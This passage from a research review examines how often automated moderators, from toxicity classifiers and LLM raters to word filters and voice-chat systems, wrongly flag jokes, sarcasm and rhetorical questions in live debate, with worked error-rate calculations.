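Alvarez and Morrier (2023), in *A Gladiatorial Arena*, were more satisfied with Perspective. They scored 122,084 contributions to Question Period, when members of the Canadian House of Commons question ministers, from 2006 to 2021. The average toxicity score was 0.054 and the highest was 0.72, so a moderator set to the Coral Project's default threshold of 0.8 would have flagged none of the contributions. Alvarez and Morrier nevertheless found significant evidence of insults, so the low scores probably reflect the formal language members use to deliver them.

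To check the scores, each of the two authors read the same 500 contributions and decided which were toxic under a standard definition. Their verdicts correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.44 and 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also differed a good deal from each other. Of the contributions with above-average scores, one author called 65.3 percent toxic and the other 24.2 percent. The paper also gives the share of each author's toxic contributions that scored above average (70.7 and 83.3 percent). If *N* is the number of contributions with above-average scores, the totals follow:

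first author's toxic contributions = 0.653 × *N* ÷ 0.707 = 0.92 × *N*

second author's toxic contributions = 0.242 × *N* ÷ 0.833 = 0.29 × *N*

The first author found about three times as many toxic contributions as the second did in the same 500 texts, using the same definition.

Goyal, Chandra and Singh (2025) ran the most direct test on election debates, in *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates*. They labelled 2,239 lines from six debates held between 2016 and 2024, and classed 350 as personal attacks. A line counted as an attack if it met any one of ten criteria, including ridicule, sarcasm or mockery, and being emotional rather than factual.

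They first tried HateBERT, a language model trained on text from abusive Reddit communities, with no further training on debates. It found 94.3 percent of the attacks, but only 15.9 percent of the lines it flagged contained one. By these figures, it flagged 1,746 of the 1,889 lines without an attack, a false positive rate of 92.4 percent. The model flagged nearly everything and so had hardly learned the task, which means the result may reflect the set-up more than the language of debates.

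Five general language models did much better on a random sample of 224 lines, of which 35 were attacks. The researchers gave each model a definition of a personal attack and asked for a verdict and a short reason. They report precision and recall, from which one can work out the counts:

| Model | Attacks found (of 35) | Other lines flagged (of 189) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 13 | 6.9% |
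| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 11 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 10 | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 13 | 6.9% |
| Grok 3 | 32 | 18 | 9.5% |

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may well do better. Because the sample was random, the models also seldom had the line that a remark was answering. The most important limitation here is that the labels count mockery as an offence, so a model got credit for flagging a sarcastic line. Under a rule that allows sarcasm, some of the attacks in the table would become false positives, and the results don't show how many.

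Goyal and colleagues also trained BERT, a smaller language model, on their labelled lines. In a test on a random tenth of the lines, it wrongly flagged 16 of the 189 that contained no attack (8.5 percent). When trained on the 2016 and 2020 debates and tested on the whole debate of 10 September 2024, it wrongly flagged 27 of the lines without an attack, which also numbered 189 (14.3 percent). The second test is closer to real use, because every live debate is new to the software. The paper reports 90.6 percent precision on that debate, but this figure averages the results for attacks and non-attacks, weighted towards the far more numerous non-attacks. Of the 61 lines the model called attacks, 34 (56 percent) were attacks.

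### Flagged moments in podcasts

Rizwan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, used Perspective on a much larger scale. They collected 12,322 episodes of 52 American political podcasts from 2022 and 2023, transcribed them with Whisper and used a second program to tell the speakers apart. They then split each speaker's words into 17-second chunks and combined up to four chunks into a segment of about a minute. Each segment received the score of its highest-scoring chunk and counted as toxic if that score was 0.7 or more. They analysed 15,758 toxic segments, each with the ten segments before it and the ten after.

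Taking the highest of several scores makes false flags more likely. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags a proportion *f* of harmless chunks, and that its errors are independent of each other:

chance of a false flag on a segment of four harmless chunks = 1 − (1 − *f*)⁴

If *f* is 1 percent, this comes to 3.9 percent. An operator who scores a long turn piece by piece and acts on the worst piece raises the error rate in the same way.

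Rizwan and colleagues checked the segments that Perspective rated toxic in three ways. Two versions of the Detoxify classifier agreed with Perspective on nearly 93 percent of them. GPT-4o, using Perspective's definition, agreed on 86 percent. Two people read 100 segments chosen at random and judged 86 of them toxic, vulgar or attacking. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are for right-leaning podcasts, and the researchers report similar trends for left-leaning ones.

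The human check is the most useful of the three, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and probably makes some of the same mistakes as Perspective. It found that Perspective's precision was 86 percent, though with only 100 segments the true figure could be between about 78 and 92 percent. The annotators read the words without hearing the voices, and "vulgar" would include friendly swearing. They also read only segments that Perspective had flagged, so the study does not measure Perspective's false positive rate.

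The study also used a separate model to detect hyperbole, or deliberate exaggeration. In right-leaning podcasts, the model found it in 18 percent of toxic segments and in no more than 9.2 percent of the segments at any position before or after them. People may exaggerate more when they are being abusive, or Perspective may mistake exaggeration for abuse. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody labelled the jokes. *Lovett or Leave It*, a comedy show about politics, and another podcast, *Mea Culpa*, together supplied about 45 percent of the toxic segments from left-leaning podcasts.

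The researchers suggest using such methods live to alert hosts and guests to rising toxicity, reward good conduct with points and badges, and automatically stop the recording after extreme violations. Their results give reason for caution. They asked models to find the moments where a conversation changed in tone, topic or toxicity, and compared the answers with those of three annotators. On right-leaning podcasts, about a third of the moments picked by the best model, an audio version of GPT-4o, matched nothing that most annotators had marked, even though the model was allowed to be up to four segments out. The annotators often disagreed too. Of the 614 moments that at least one of them marked in those podcasts, a majority agreed on 266.

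### What human moderators do with a joke

A fair test of an automated moderator compares it with human moderators. *WHoW* (Chen, Frermann and Lau, 2024) examined what moderators say in 108 Intelligence Squared debates and 88 radio panels on the public network NPR. Intelligence Squared is an American series in which two teams argue for and against a motion. People labelled 5,657 of the moderators' sentences, and GPT-4o labelled another 15,494. The labels record why the moderator spoke (to inform, to coordinate or for social reasons), what kind of act the sentence was and whom it addressed.

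Some of the sentences deal directly with jokes and insults. One moderator told the room, "I think it was a rhetorical question, and it got a good laugh." Another said, "honestly, I don't think that was ... a personal attack". Both moderators interpreted a remark for everyone present and, in doing so, ruled it acceptable. The first also relied on the audience's laughter, evidence that a text classifier normally lacks.

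Moderators can also respond to an insult without punishing anyone. In one debate the moderator said, "Jared Bernstein, the guy you called 'nuts' just said you're unfair." The remark reminds everyone of the insult, makes a joke of it and invites Bernstein to answer the complaint. In another example the moderator steps in because the exchange is "turning into a personal attack". An automated moderator that can only warn, mute or eject people cannot make a joke like the one about Bernstein.

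Such rulings are rare. By the human labels, a debate moderator spoke about 151 sentences per debate, 12 percent of them had a social motive, and about 1 percent of those were interpretations:

151 × 0.12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.18 per debate

That is roughly one in every five or six debates, though this is a crude estimate based on a rounded figure of 1 percent. The moderators mostly managed time and turns. The labels cover only the moderators' own sentences, so they do not show how many jokes and sharp questions moderators let pass without comment, although staying silent is usually a judgement too.

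GPT-4o was fair but imperfect at judging what moderators were doing. It labelled 36 percent of the debate moderators' sentences as instructions, while people labelled only 15 percent of the same sentences that way. Much of the gap came from explanations of the rules, which GPT-4o treated as commands. GPT-4o also had the five turns before each sentence and the two after it, but a live system cannot wait for the next two turns. People found the task hard too, with an agreement score of only 0.41 on whether a debate moderator's sentence had a social motive.

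*Point of Order* (2025) reports a similar check on recorded government meetings. A GPT model labelled what each speaker was doing, and its labels matched 68 percent of individual human judgements and 81.5 percent of majority judgements. This agreement looks reasonable for a task in which several labels can fit, but the study did not test whether the model could judge if a speaker deserved a sanction.

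### Calls to order

Parliaments keep a record of sanctions by human moderators. In the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, the president of the session can call a member to order by name for an insult or a disruption. In *Analysing Calls to Order in German Parliamentary Debates*, Smirnova, Dan and Mayr (2026) searched the proceedings from 1949 to 2021 for the set phrases that presidents use. They found 558 contributions containing a call to order and classified the causes by hand.

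Insults to an individual were the most common cause of calls to order, with 344 cases, including the heckle "Garden gnome gone wild!" Another 120 cases involved no direct insult. In one, the Social Democrat Gerd Andres asked during someone else's speech, "How long is he actually allowed to talk, Mr President? Is that unlimited?" The president, a human moderator who could draw on Andres's tone of voice and the whole debate, called him to order for what looks like a rhetorical question. This was not necessarily a mistake, as the president may have objected to the interruption or to the implied criticism of the chair.

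The calls fell unevenly. Members of opposition parties received 460 and members of governing parties 123. Over the whole period, 5.25 percent of male members and 2.62 percent of female members received one. Smirnova and colleagues measured how closely the sanctions depended on who was presiding with a statistic called Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association):

V = √(χ² ÷ (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

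Here χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the two variables were unrelated, *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number of categories in the variable with fewer. V was √(159.9 ÷ (583 × 1)) = 0.52 between the president's identity and whether the sanctioned member was in government or opposition, and 0.80 between the president's identity and the sanctioned member's identity. The researchers conclude that calls to order are partly subjective and that presidents tend to single out particular people.

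The conclusion is plausible, but the 0.80 figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A president who served in the 1950s could only call members of the 1950s to order, so presidents and members would be associated even if every president was impartial. Opposition members may also break the rules more often, as the researchers suggest. Showing that presidents apply different standards would require several of them to judge the same remarks. The differing verdicts that Alvarez and Morrier gave on the same 500 Canadian contributions are better evidence of that kind, though neither of them was presiding over a debate.

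Jenny, Haselmayer and Kapla (2021), in *Measuring incivility in parliamentary debates*, tried to predict calls to order in the Austrian parliament with a program that rated each sentence of a speech as neutral, negative or very negative and averaged the ratings. They tested it on 340 speeches that had drawn a call to order between 1996 and 2013 and 340 that had not. It flagged 268 of the sanctioned speeches and 96 of the others, a false positive rate of 28.2 percent if the presidents' decisions are the standard. But only 340 of 32,612 speeches drew a call to order. At the same error rate, the program would have flagged about 9,100 unsanctioned speeches as well as the 268 sanctioned ones, so roughly one flag in 35 would have been correct.

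The program measured negativity, but an opposition politician can be very negative about a budget without insulting anybody. A call to order can also follow a sentence with no negative words. The president of the Bundestag once called a member to order for saying that the Oder-Neisse line between Germany and Poland was the border of peace, which was politically unacceptable at the time.

Jenny and colleagues also describe some ways that decisions by presidents of the Austrian parliament can be challenged. Parties protest when a president overlooks an offence, and the president may rule on it at a later session. The parliament has published lists of expressions that have led to calls to order, and members respond by inventing new insults. An automated moderator would also face newly invented insults.

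### What recordings cannot show

No published study appears to report false positive rates separately for jokes, sarcasm and rhetorical questions in live debate. The research on presidential debates comes closest, but its labels count sarcasm as an attack. The podcast study checked only flagged speech, and *WHoW* labelled moderators and not debaters. Researchers could fill the gap with existing recordings if people who had watched the whole debate marked the legitimate jokes and rhetorical questions. The sample would have to be fairly large. To estimate a false positive rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, with the usual 95 percent confidence, they would need

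1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

legitimate jokes, and as many rhetorical questions for a separate rate.

Even that study could not show how speakers would have reacted to a sanction from a machine. The people in these recordings answered to human moderators, to a session president or to nobody. A debater who receives an automatic warning for a joke might apologise, argue with the software, stop joking or start testing its limits, and the other participants might also change how they speak. The recording cannot be used to predict how the debate would have continued after such a warning. If a program had muted Bernstein at the word "nuts", the complaint of unfairness and the moderator's joke about it might never have happened, and it is impossible to tell from the transcript what the two teams would have said instead.

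## Automated moderators used in live discussions

Some live discussions already run with software in the moderator's place, so the speakers answer to a machine, at least in part. Operators have made different choices about how much the software may decide:

| System | What raises a flag | Who decides on the sanction | What can happen to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, 2026 (group video) | Toxicity score, word filter or a participant's report | Human supervisors, after a vote by the other participants | A temporary mute or a permanent block |
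| The same platform in 2020 | Toxicity score | A majority of the other participants | A mute of a few minutes |
| *Call of Duty* (voice chat in a shooting game) | Software that analyses speech | The game company | Penalties that include bans |
| Roblox (voice chat) | A speech classifier | A second program | A warning at first, loss of voice chat for repeat offenders |
| An experimental bot for the chat service Discord (text) | A toxicity or spam classifier | The bot itself | Deletion, a warning, eventually a ban |
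| A palaeontology conference in 2020 (written questions) | A list of banned words | The filter itself | Asterisks in place of the word |

The operators have published much more about how these systems work than about how often they are wrong.

### The Stanford platform

Researchers at Stanford University built their platform for Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. A representative sample of the public answers a survey, discusses a policy question in small groups with balanced briefing material, and then answers the survey again. Organisers can run many more groups online than in person because the online groups don't need a trained human moderator. Gelauff and colleagues count more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. The largest event, in December 2022, involved 7,863 people from 32 countries and dealt with bullying and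 harassment in virtual reality.

The software sorts people into rooms, ideally of 8 to 15. They wait in a visible queue for 45-second turns, and others can interrupt the speaker for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask for clarification.

The platform handles possible abuse in these steps:

1. Speech recognition transcribes each turn live.
2. A program gives the transcript a toxicity score. The platform used Perspective for this until May 2026, when the team switched to a scoring service that it runs itself.
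3. A simple word filter, with a separate list for each language, checks the same transcript.
4. If the score is above the threshold or the filter finds a listed word, the platform reports the remark as potentially abusive. Participants can also report each other as abusive or off-topic.
5. The platform polls everyone in the room except the person reported and, if there is one, the person who made the report.
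6. The result goes to human supervisors, who can enter the room unseen, read the transcript and play recordings of the turns.
7. A supervisor can send the speaker a message, stop them from speaking for a while, or block them from the platform permanently.

Suppose the hospital question set off this process in a room of eleven. The software would have judged only the words, but the ten voters would have heard the claim about devoted staff, the question and the tone of voice, and a supervisor could listen to the recording before acting. The debater would probably have finished speaking by then, so a false flag need not cut anyone off, but a real insult would also go unanswered for longer.

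The safeguard depends on supervisors having time to listen. A few administrators usually oversee an event, and one event in October 2025 filled 682 rooms, though not necessarily all at once. A busy supervisor might follow the vote without listening.

Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes an earlier version that gave participants more power. When a remark reached the toxicity threshold, the system polled the listeners, and if a majority agreed that it was offensive, the speaker could not speak for a few minutes. The team restructured the voting in January 2023 and added automatic escalation for high toxicity scores in October 2023. Gelauff and colleagues do not explain whether escalation bypasses the vote, but they write that they now require a human decision for most AI interventions in live discussions.

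#### Unknown accuracy

Gelauff and colleagues include a detailed, dated list of changes to the software, but they give no counts of flags, votes or sanctions, so the platform's accuracy on jokes or any other content is unreported. They also publish no comparison between Perspective and the service that replaced it.

Average satisfaction ratings reveal little about an automated moderator's rare mistakes. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 event on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 groups, and reports that people rate the platform at least as highly as human moderators. If ten of the 962 had been wrongly muted and rated the platform 0 out of 10 instead of 8, the average would have fallen by only about 0.08 points (10 × 8 ÷ 962).

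The team could probably measure accuracy from existing data, because the platform keeps transcripts, recordings and a log of supervisors' interventions. Reviewers could listen to every flagged turn and the discussion before it, then decide which flags were wrong. Nearly all turns in such discussions are presumably legitimate, so dividing the wrong flags by the total number of turns would give a good estimate of the false positive rate.

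The log would need checking first. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault hid the prompts that encourage quiet participants to speak, but the platform still recorded them as shown.

### A bot that deletes, warns and bans

Bonechi (2024), in *Development of an Automated Moderator for Deliberative Events*, designed a Discord bot (an automated account) to take over more of the human moderator's job. One classifier looks for toxic messages and another for spam. If either flags a message, the bot deletes it, warns the writer and alerts an administrator. After a set number of warnings, it bans the writer. Participants can report problems to human facilitators, but the bot acts without waiting for a person.

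The classifiers read written messages, so the bot is evidence about live text discussion, not speech. Deletion has a plausible benefit in that setting. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Horta Ribeiro and others in which automatically deleting rule-breaking comments improved users' later posting, while hiding them did not. It also cites a warning that AI agents may censor too much. Both effects could occur at once, since a writer whose joke is deleted may become more polite and also stop joking.

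Bonechi trained the toxicity classifier on English comments. The bot machine-translates messages in other languages into English before classifying them, which adds another chance for humour to be misinterpreted. An affectionate insult in Italian, for example, may have no English equivalent of the same strength, and a harsher translation would make the bot more likely to delete the message.

Accuracy on a test set of English comments was 89.8 percent, but it fell to 72.2 percent on comments in other languages. Bonechi doesn't print false positive rates, though one can work them out. The multilingual test contained 14,410 toxic and 49,402 harmless comments. Let *a* be the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught and *b* the share of harmless comments that it passed. For a classifier that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the two, and Bonechi reports 0.765:

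0.226 × *a* + 0.774 × *b* = 0.722

(*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 = 0.765

The solution is *a* = 0.84 and *b* = 0.69. These values also reproduce the precision and F1 that Bonechi reports, so the calculation is probably right. Bonechi doesn't say what share of the comments in the English test set were toxic, but the published figures fit a share of about a tenth.

| | English comments | Comments in other languages, after translation |
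|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | about 9% | about 31% |
| Flags that were wrong | about 52% | about 56% |

The paper's precision figures of 93.3 and 82.5 percent look much better because they are weighted averages over both classes, as is the precision Goyal and colleagues reported for the 2024 presidential debate. The test comments came from websites rather than deliberations, and a current model might do better. But if it performed as it did in these tests, the bot would delete roughly one in three harmless multilingual messages.

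#### What five test users could not reveal

Bonechi also tested the bot in a simulated event with an agenda and five test users, who wrote in different languages. Bonechi encouraged them to use inappropriate language and send spam to see whether the bot would catch it. This was a reasonable way to check that deletion, warnings and bans worked, but it couldn't show how the bot treats humour.

People who have been told to misbehave make few legitimate remarks, so the bot has few chances to produce a false positive. When it deletes one of their messages, the deletion looks correct even if the message was a friendly joke. The testers also had no stake in the topic, so they had little reason to use the sarcasm and sharp rhetorical questions that arise when people try to win an argument.

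Five people would be too few in any case. Suppose they had sent 20 legitimate jokes between them and the bot had deleted none. The true false positive rate for jokes could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence, be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

A more informative trial would bring together people who disagree about a real question, without telling them to be rude. Afterwards, the researcher would ask the writer of each deleted message what they meant and the readers how they took it. Bonechi acknowledges that the simulation was not a real event and plans a test at one.

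Discord's own enforcement, which is separate from bots like this one, has also had problems. Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that a bug may have caused about 8,200 mistaken bans.

### Palaeontologists and the word "bone"

The simplest automated moderators check each word against a list of banned words. In 2020 the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology held its annual meeting online, and attendees typed their questions after each talk. The platform, run by Convey Services, came with a ready-made profanity filter. It blocked "bone", "sexual" and "Hell", according to Vice's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word 'Bone' at a Paleontology Conference*. When the *Tyrannosaurus* expert Thomas Holtz mentioned the Hell Creek Formation in an answer, the filter replaced "Hell" with asterisks.

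The filter also blocked "Wang" but not "Johnson", although both surnames are slang for penis. Jack Tseng, a palaeontologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the filter very amusing until he saw the name of several colleagues on the list, which disturbed him. Smithsonian magazine's *Hypersensitive Profanity Filter Censors ‘Bone’ at Paleontology Conference* reports that the head of Convey Services conceded that the filter was "too tight".

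The blocked words did not have to be part of a joke for this to happen, so the case concerns vocabulary rather than humour. It is still relevant to spoken debate because the Stanford platform also uses a word filter. People discussing harassment in virtual reality may need to quote an insult to argue about it. On that platform, a listed word leads to a vote, so the other participants have a chance to recognise the quotation.

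The conference also shows, on a small scale, how people react to a machine's mistakes. Attendees joked about the filter, wrote "Heck Creek" to get round it and complained to the organisers. Holtz collected the banned words in a spreadsheet, and the organisers had them unblocked one by one. This worked because the errors were obvious to everyone. A wrongly high toxicity score is much harder to spot. If the software mutes a debater for a sarcastic remark, the other participants see only that the debater has gone quiet, and some may assume the mute was deserved.

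### Keeping a discussion on the agenda

Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) point out in *PerspectiveMod* that moderators of online discussions do much more than police content. The Stanford platform relies mostly on its agenda to keep people on the subject. A recorded prompt introduces each item, and the screen shows arguments for and against it. A participant who thinks the group has finished can click a button that asks the others whether to move on. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes. If it never agrees, the software moves it on at 120 percent of the allotted time, or at 100 percent for the last item.

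None of this requires software to decide whether a remark is relevant. Gelauff and colleagues write that the structure was enough to keep the conversation on topic in most cases, though they give no figures. A low relevance estimate doesn't trigger a report, so "And Santa Claus is picking up the bill" could score very low without consequences for the speaker unless a listener reported it as off-topic. That report would lead to a vote by people who knew what the remark was answering.

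In 2020 the team was also testing a prompt for conversations that seemed to have gone off track. Ashish Goel, one of the platform's designers, said at the time that the tools for managing the agenda "aren't perfect yet". A mistaken prompt does little harm because it only reminds people of the subject, whereas a mistaken mute stops someone from making a point.

Bonechi's bot posts agenda messages at set times and doesn't judge relevance. However, its spam classifier was trained on tweets that included meaningless posts, so it could mislabel as spam a one-line joke that makes sense only as a reply. The bot would then delete the joke and issue a warning, as it would for an insult.

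#### Rating what a remark contributes

A language model can make a finer judgement than a relevance score by assessing what a remark adds to the discussion. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, tested this on 30 contributions from the Stanford platform. They gave GPT-4 each contribution along with the agenda item and everything that people had said about it earlier. The model then rated, from 1 to 5, how far it agreed that the contribution:

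- included examples or anecdotes to support the point
- introduced new ideas, perspectives or solutions
- built on the previous statements and the proposal
- raised points likely to improve the discussion that followed

Eight research assistants rated the same contributions. The researchers measured how well they agreed with this formula:

agreement = 1 − (average variance of the ratings for a contribution ÷ 2)

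The 2 is the variance of ratings chosen at random from 1 to 5. Agreement was highest, at 0.61, on whether a contribution built on what came before, which is the question closest to relevance. That corresponds to a variance of 0.79, so ratings typically differed from their average by about 0.9 points. Agreement on novelty was only 0.45. Even people who knew the whole discussion so far often gave the same contribution different ratings.

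The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 or the human raters came closer to the average of the remaining raters. GPT-4 came closer than individual people on all four questions and closer than pairs on three, but groups of three came closer than GPT-4 on all four. GPT-4 was also stricter about supporting examples, with an average rating of 2.50, compared with 3.14 from people. That could lower its ratings of rhetorical questions, which make a point without giving an example.

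The study can't show how GPT-4 would rate a quick retort, because the researchers excluded every contribution whose transcript had fewer than 100 characters. They reasoned that short statements are often less reliable and more likely to be technical queries or clarifications. The hospital question (42 characters) and the Santa Claus remark (39) would both have been excluded.

Each rating took less than two seconds, and the researchers suggest that the platform could use them during a live discussion. They used the ratings more cautiously themselves, to compare average quality with and without prompts to speak. An average over thousands of contributions can be reliable even if many individual ratings are wrong, but a warning to one speaker depends on a single rating being right.

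### Voice chat in games

Game companies moderate far more live speech than the organisers of deliberations do. In August 2023 Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, began testing ToxMod, Modulate's program for monitoring voice chat. According to PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat*, ToxMod reports the type of behaviour and rates its severity, and Activision decides on the penalty. Staff may also review recordings to understand the context of an outburst.

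ToxMod relies on some of the cues a listener would use to recognise banter. TechSpot reports that the software looks for keywords in transcripts and considers how other players react and what emotions they show. It also estimates the age and gender of the speaker and the listeners. Reactions such as laughter are a promising clue. Estimating age and gender is riskier, because a wrong guess could change how the software interprets a remark.

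Modulate has claimed that ToxMod "intuitively understands" the difference between friendly trash talk and harmful behaviour. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Call of Duty's new AI chat moderator* reasonably questioned this because many people struggle to make that distinction. None of these reports gives a false positive rate for friendly insults, which is needed to test the claim.

According to slides on the National Academies website, some players enjoy aggressive trash talk, while others, especially young and vulnerable ones, would rather not hear even mild swearing. This is less of a problem in a debate, where the organiser can explain the rules of conduct before anyone speaks.

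#### Reports from other players

Games also provide some evidence about how far to trust complaints from the people in a conversation. In a case study of *Call of Duty*, Modulate (2024) found that only about 23 percent of players' reports contained actionable evidence of a rule violation. The other 77 percent were not necessarily false, since a player can complain honestly even if the recording contains too little to act on. Modulate's own software judged the evidence, and the company benefits if its software looks more reliable than the players.

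Another option is to act only when the software and the players agree. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) proposes this for text chat in *Rainbow Six Siege*. After a match, the system would act on players whom the ToxBuster classifier had flagged and other players had reported for their chat. During one week, 5.47 percent of players were reported for chat and 25.64 percent for disruptive behaviour.

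Classifier flags and player reports tend to be wrong for different reasons. The classifier may react to a rude word in a friendly message, and a player who has just lost may report an opponent out of annoyance. Requiring both signals would remove many of these errors, but some jokes would still trigger both. For instance, a friendly insult between two teammates could contain a swear word and be reported by a third player who didn't know they were friends.

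### Whether listeners should vote on a flag

The Stanford poll also combines software with the judgement of the people present, but it asks the whole group instead of waiting for a complaint. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on online deliberation, mentions an early version of this idea in which participants could tell the bot whether to block a user. The Stanford platform's developers call it "AI-assisted" because the group, not the AI, makes decisions at crucial points.

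Having participants vote on remarks works well for humour, because they heard the whole exchange. They also answer privately, so nobody has to defend an unpopular speaker in front of the group. Goel points out that a human moderator can't keep taking people aside to ask whether a remark offended them, whereas software can ask everyone at once on their own screens.

A vote on a remark can turn into a vote on the speaker's opinion. If seven of the eleven people in the room favour the payroll tax cut and the debater who asked the hospital question opposes it, seven of the ten voters disagree with the debater. If six of them find the question offensive because it hurt their case, the debater loses by six votes to four. Someone who made an equally sharp joke in favour of the cut would probably win the vote. The published descriptions don't show whether this happens on the platform, but if it does,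 people with minority views have the most to lose.

The voters may also miss the joke. The platform usually assigns people to rooms at random, so most of them are strangers with no history of teasing each other. A deadpan remark may puzzle them, and people from different backgrounds may disagree about what is funny. When most listeners misunderstand a joke, their votes confirm the software's mistake and make it look better justified.

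Majorities can also make the opposite mistake. If nine people laugh at a joke about the tenth person's religion, a poll will probably clear the speaker. In Kumar and colleagues' study, very religious people and past targets of abuse judged comments more strictly, but in a poll their votes count the same as anyone else's, even when the joke is about them.

The poll's question therefore matters a great deal. In the 2020 version, voters had to confirm whether the speaker was saying something offensive, and even a sharp but fair argument can be offensive. *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?* (Oh and Downey, 2025) distinguishes incivility from intolerance because the two have different implications for democracy. A poll could reflect that distinction by asking whether the remark attacked someone for who they are. The hospital question would clearly not be such an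 attack, however annoying the other side found it.

Some practical details could also distort the vote. Errors in the platform's optional subtitles could sway some voters. Holding a poll suggests that something was wrong with the remark, which may make people more likely to condemn it. Low turnout could also matter. If only three people respond, two votes can decide whether to move to the next agenda item, but Gelauff and colleagues do not state the rule for votes on conduct.

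The organisers could test for most of these problems. They could occasionally run the poll on a remark that nobody had flagged, to find out how often people condemn ordinary speech when asked. Many participants complete a survey of their opinions before the discussion, so if the platform stores individual votes, researchers could compare how people voted on speakers they agreed with and speakers they opposed.

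## How small error rates add up to bans

Suppose an automated moderator monitors an online deliberation of 60,000 turns, 1 percent of them truly toxic. It catches 80 percent of the toxic turns and wrongly flags 3 percent of the legitimate ones, which sounds fairly accurate. These rates are assumptions for illustration, but the size is realistic. At the Stanford platform's default of 45 seconds a turn, 60,000 turns take 750 hours, or 300 rooms of ten people talking for two and a half hours, with each person speaking 20 times. Gelauff and colleagues list an event in December 2022 with 1,736 hours of room time.

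toxic turns = 60,000 × 0.01 = 600

correct flags = 600 × 0.80 = 480

false flags = 59,400 × 0.03 = 1,782

precision = 480 ÷ (480 + 1,782) = 21%

Almost four in five flags are wrong because legitimate turns outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1. Real classifiers have done as badly. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020), researchers read 1,000 chess comments that hate speech classifiers had flagged, and 82.4 percent were false positives. Those classifiers are old and judged written comments.

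The same mistakes can look rare or common depending on whether they are measured against all posts or only against enforcement actions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 percent for Facebook in mid-2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake.

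### Published rates for live speech

Roblox's 2026 voice classifier allows a version of the calculation with measured error rates. On English speech it catches 67.9 percent of violations at a false positive rate of 1 percent, according to Roblox. The published precision of 68.5 percent depends on how common abuse was in the company's test recordings, which one can work out:

base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) = (false positive rate × precision) ÷ (recall × (1 − precision))

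This gives a base rate of about 3.1 percent. In a debate with less abuse, precision would be lower:

| Truly toxic turns | Correct flags in 60,000 turns | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (Roblox's test) | 1,263 | 581 | 68% |
| 1% | 407 | 594 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 599 | 6% |

The table treats each turn as one clip, but the classifier is designed for clips of up to 15 seconds. A full 45-second turn contains three such clips. If each has a 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. The assumed rate is therefore about what a good 2026 classifier would produce on long turns.

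There appears to be no published figure for how common toxic turns are in moderated debates. The nearest evidence on live speech comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025), which covers 207 million player-matches, each being one player in one *Call of Duty* match. ToxMod flagged the player's speech in 0.037 percent of them, so even if every flag was wrong, it falsely flagged only about one player-match in 2,700. That is far below 3 percent, but many of those players may have said nothing, and the rate is per match rather than per turn.

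Modulate also claims a precision above 98 percent for ToxMod in *GTA Online*. A system can reach that figure by flagging only the most blatant abuse, so the claim means little without a figure for the share of abuse ToxMod catches.

Toxicity rates in written conversation fall both above and below the assumed 1 percent. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) cites an estimate that 3.82 percent of chat messages on the streaming site Twitch are toxic. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, found toxicity in 0.76 percent of 124,757 conversations between software developers.

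### Three flags and a ban

Now take one speaker who makes 20 legitimate turns under a rule that bans anyone with three flags. If every turn has the same chance *f* of a false flag, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* flags in *n* turns:

P(*k* flags) = C(*n*, *k*) × *f*ᵏ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* turns get the flags. For two flags in 20 turns it is 190.

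| False flags in 20 turns | Ordinary speaker, *f* = 3% | Habitual joker, *f* = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97²⁰ = 54.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 20 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹ = 33.6% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 190 × 0.03² × 0.97¹⁸ = 9.9% | 22.9% |
| 3 or more (a ban) | 2.1% | 59.5% |

The joker's false positive rate is five times the ordinary speaker's, but the joker is 28 times as likely to be banned. At low rates, the chance of three flags grows roughly with the cube of *f*, so small differences in *f* between speakers lead to large differences in their chance of a ban.

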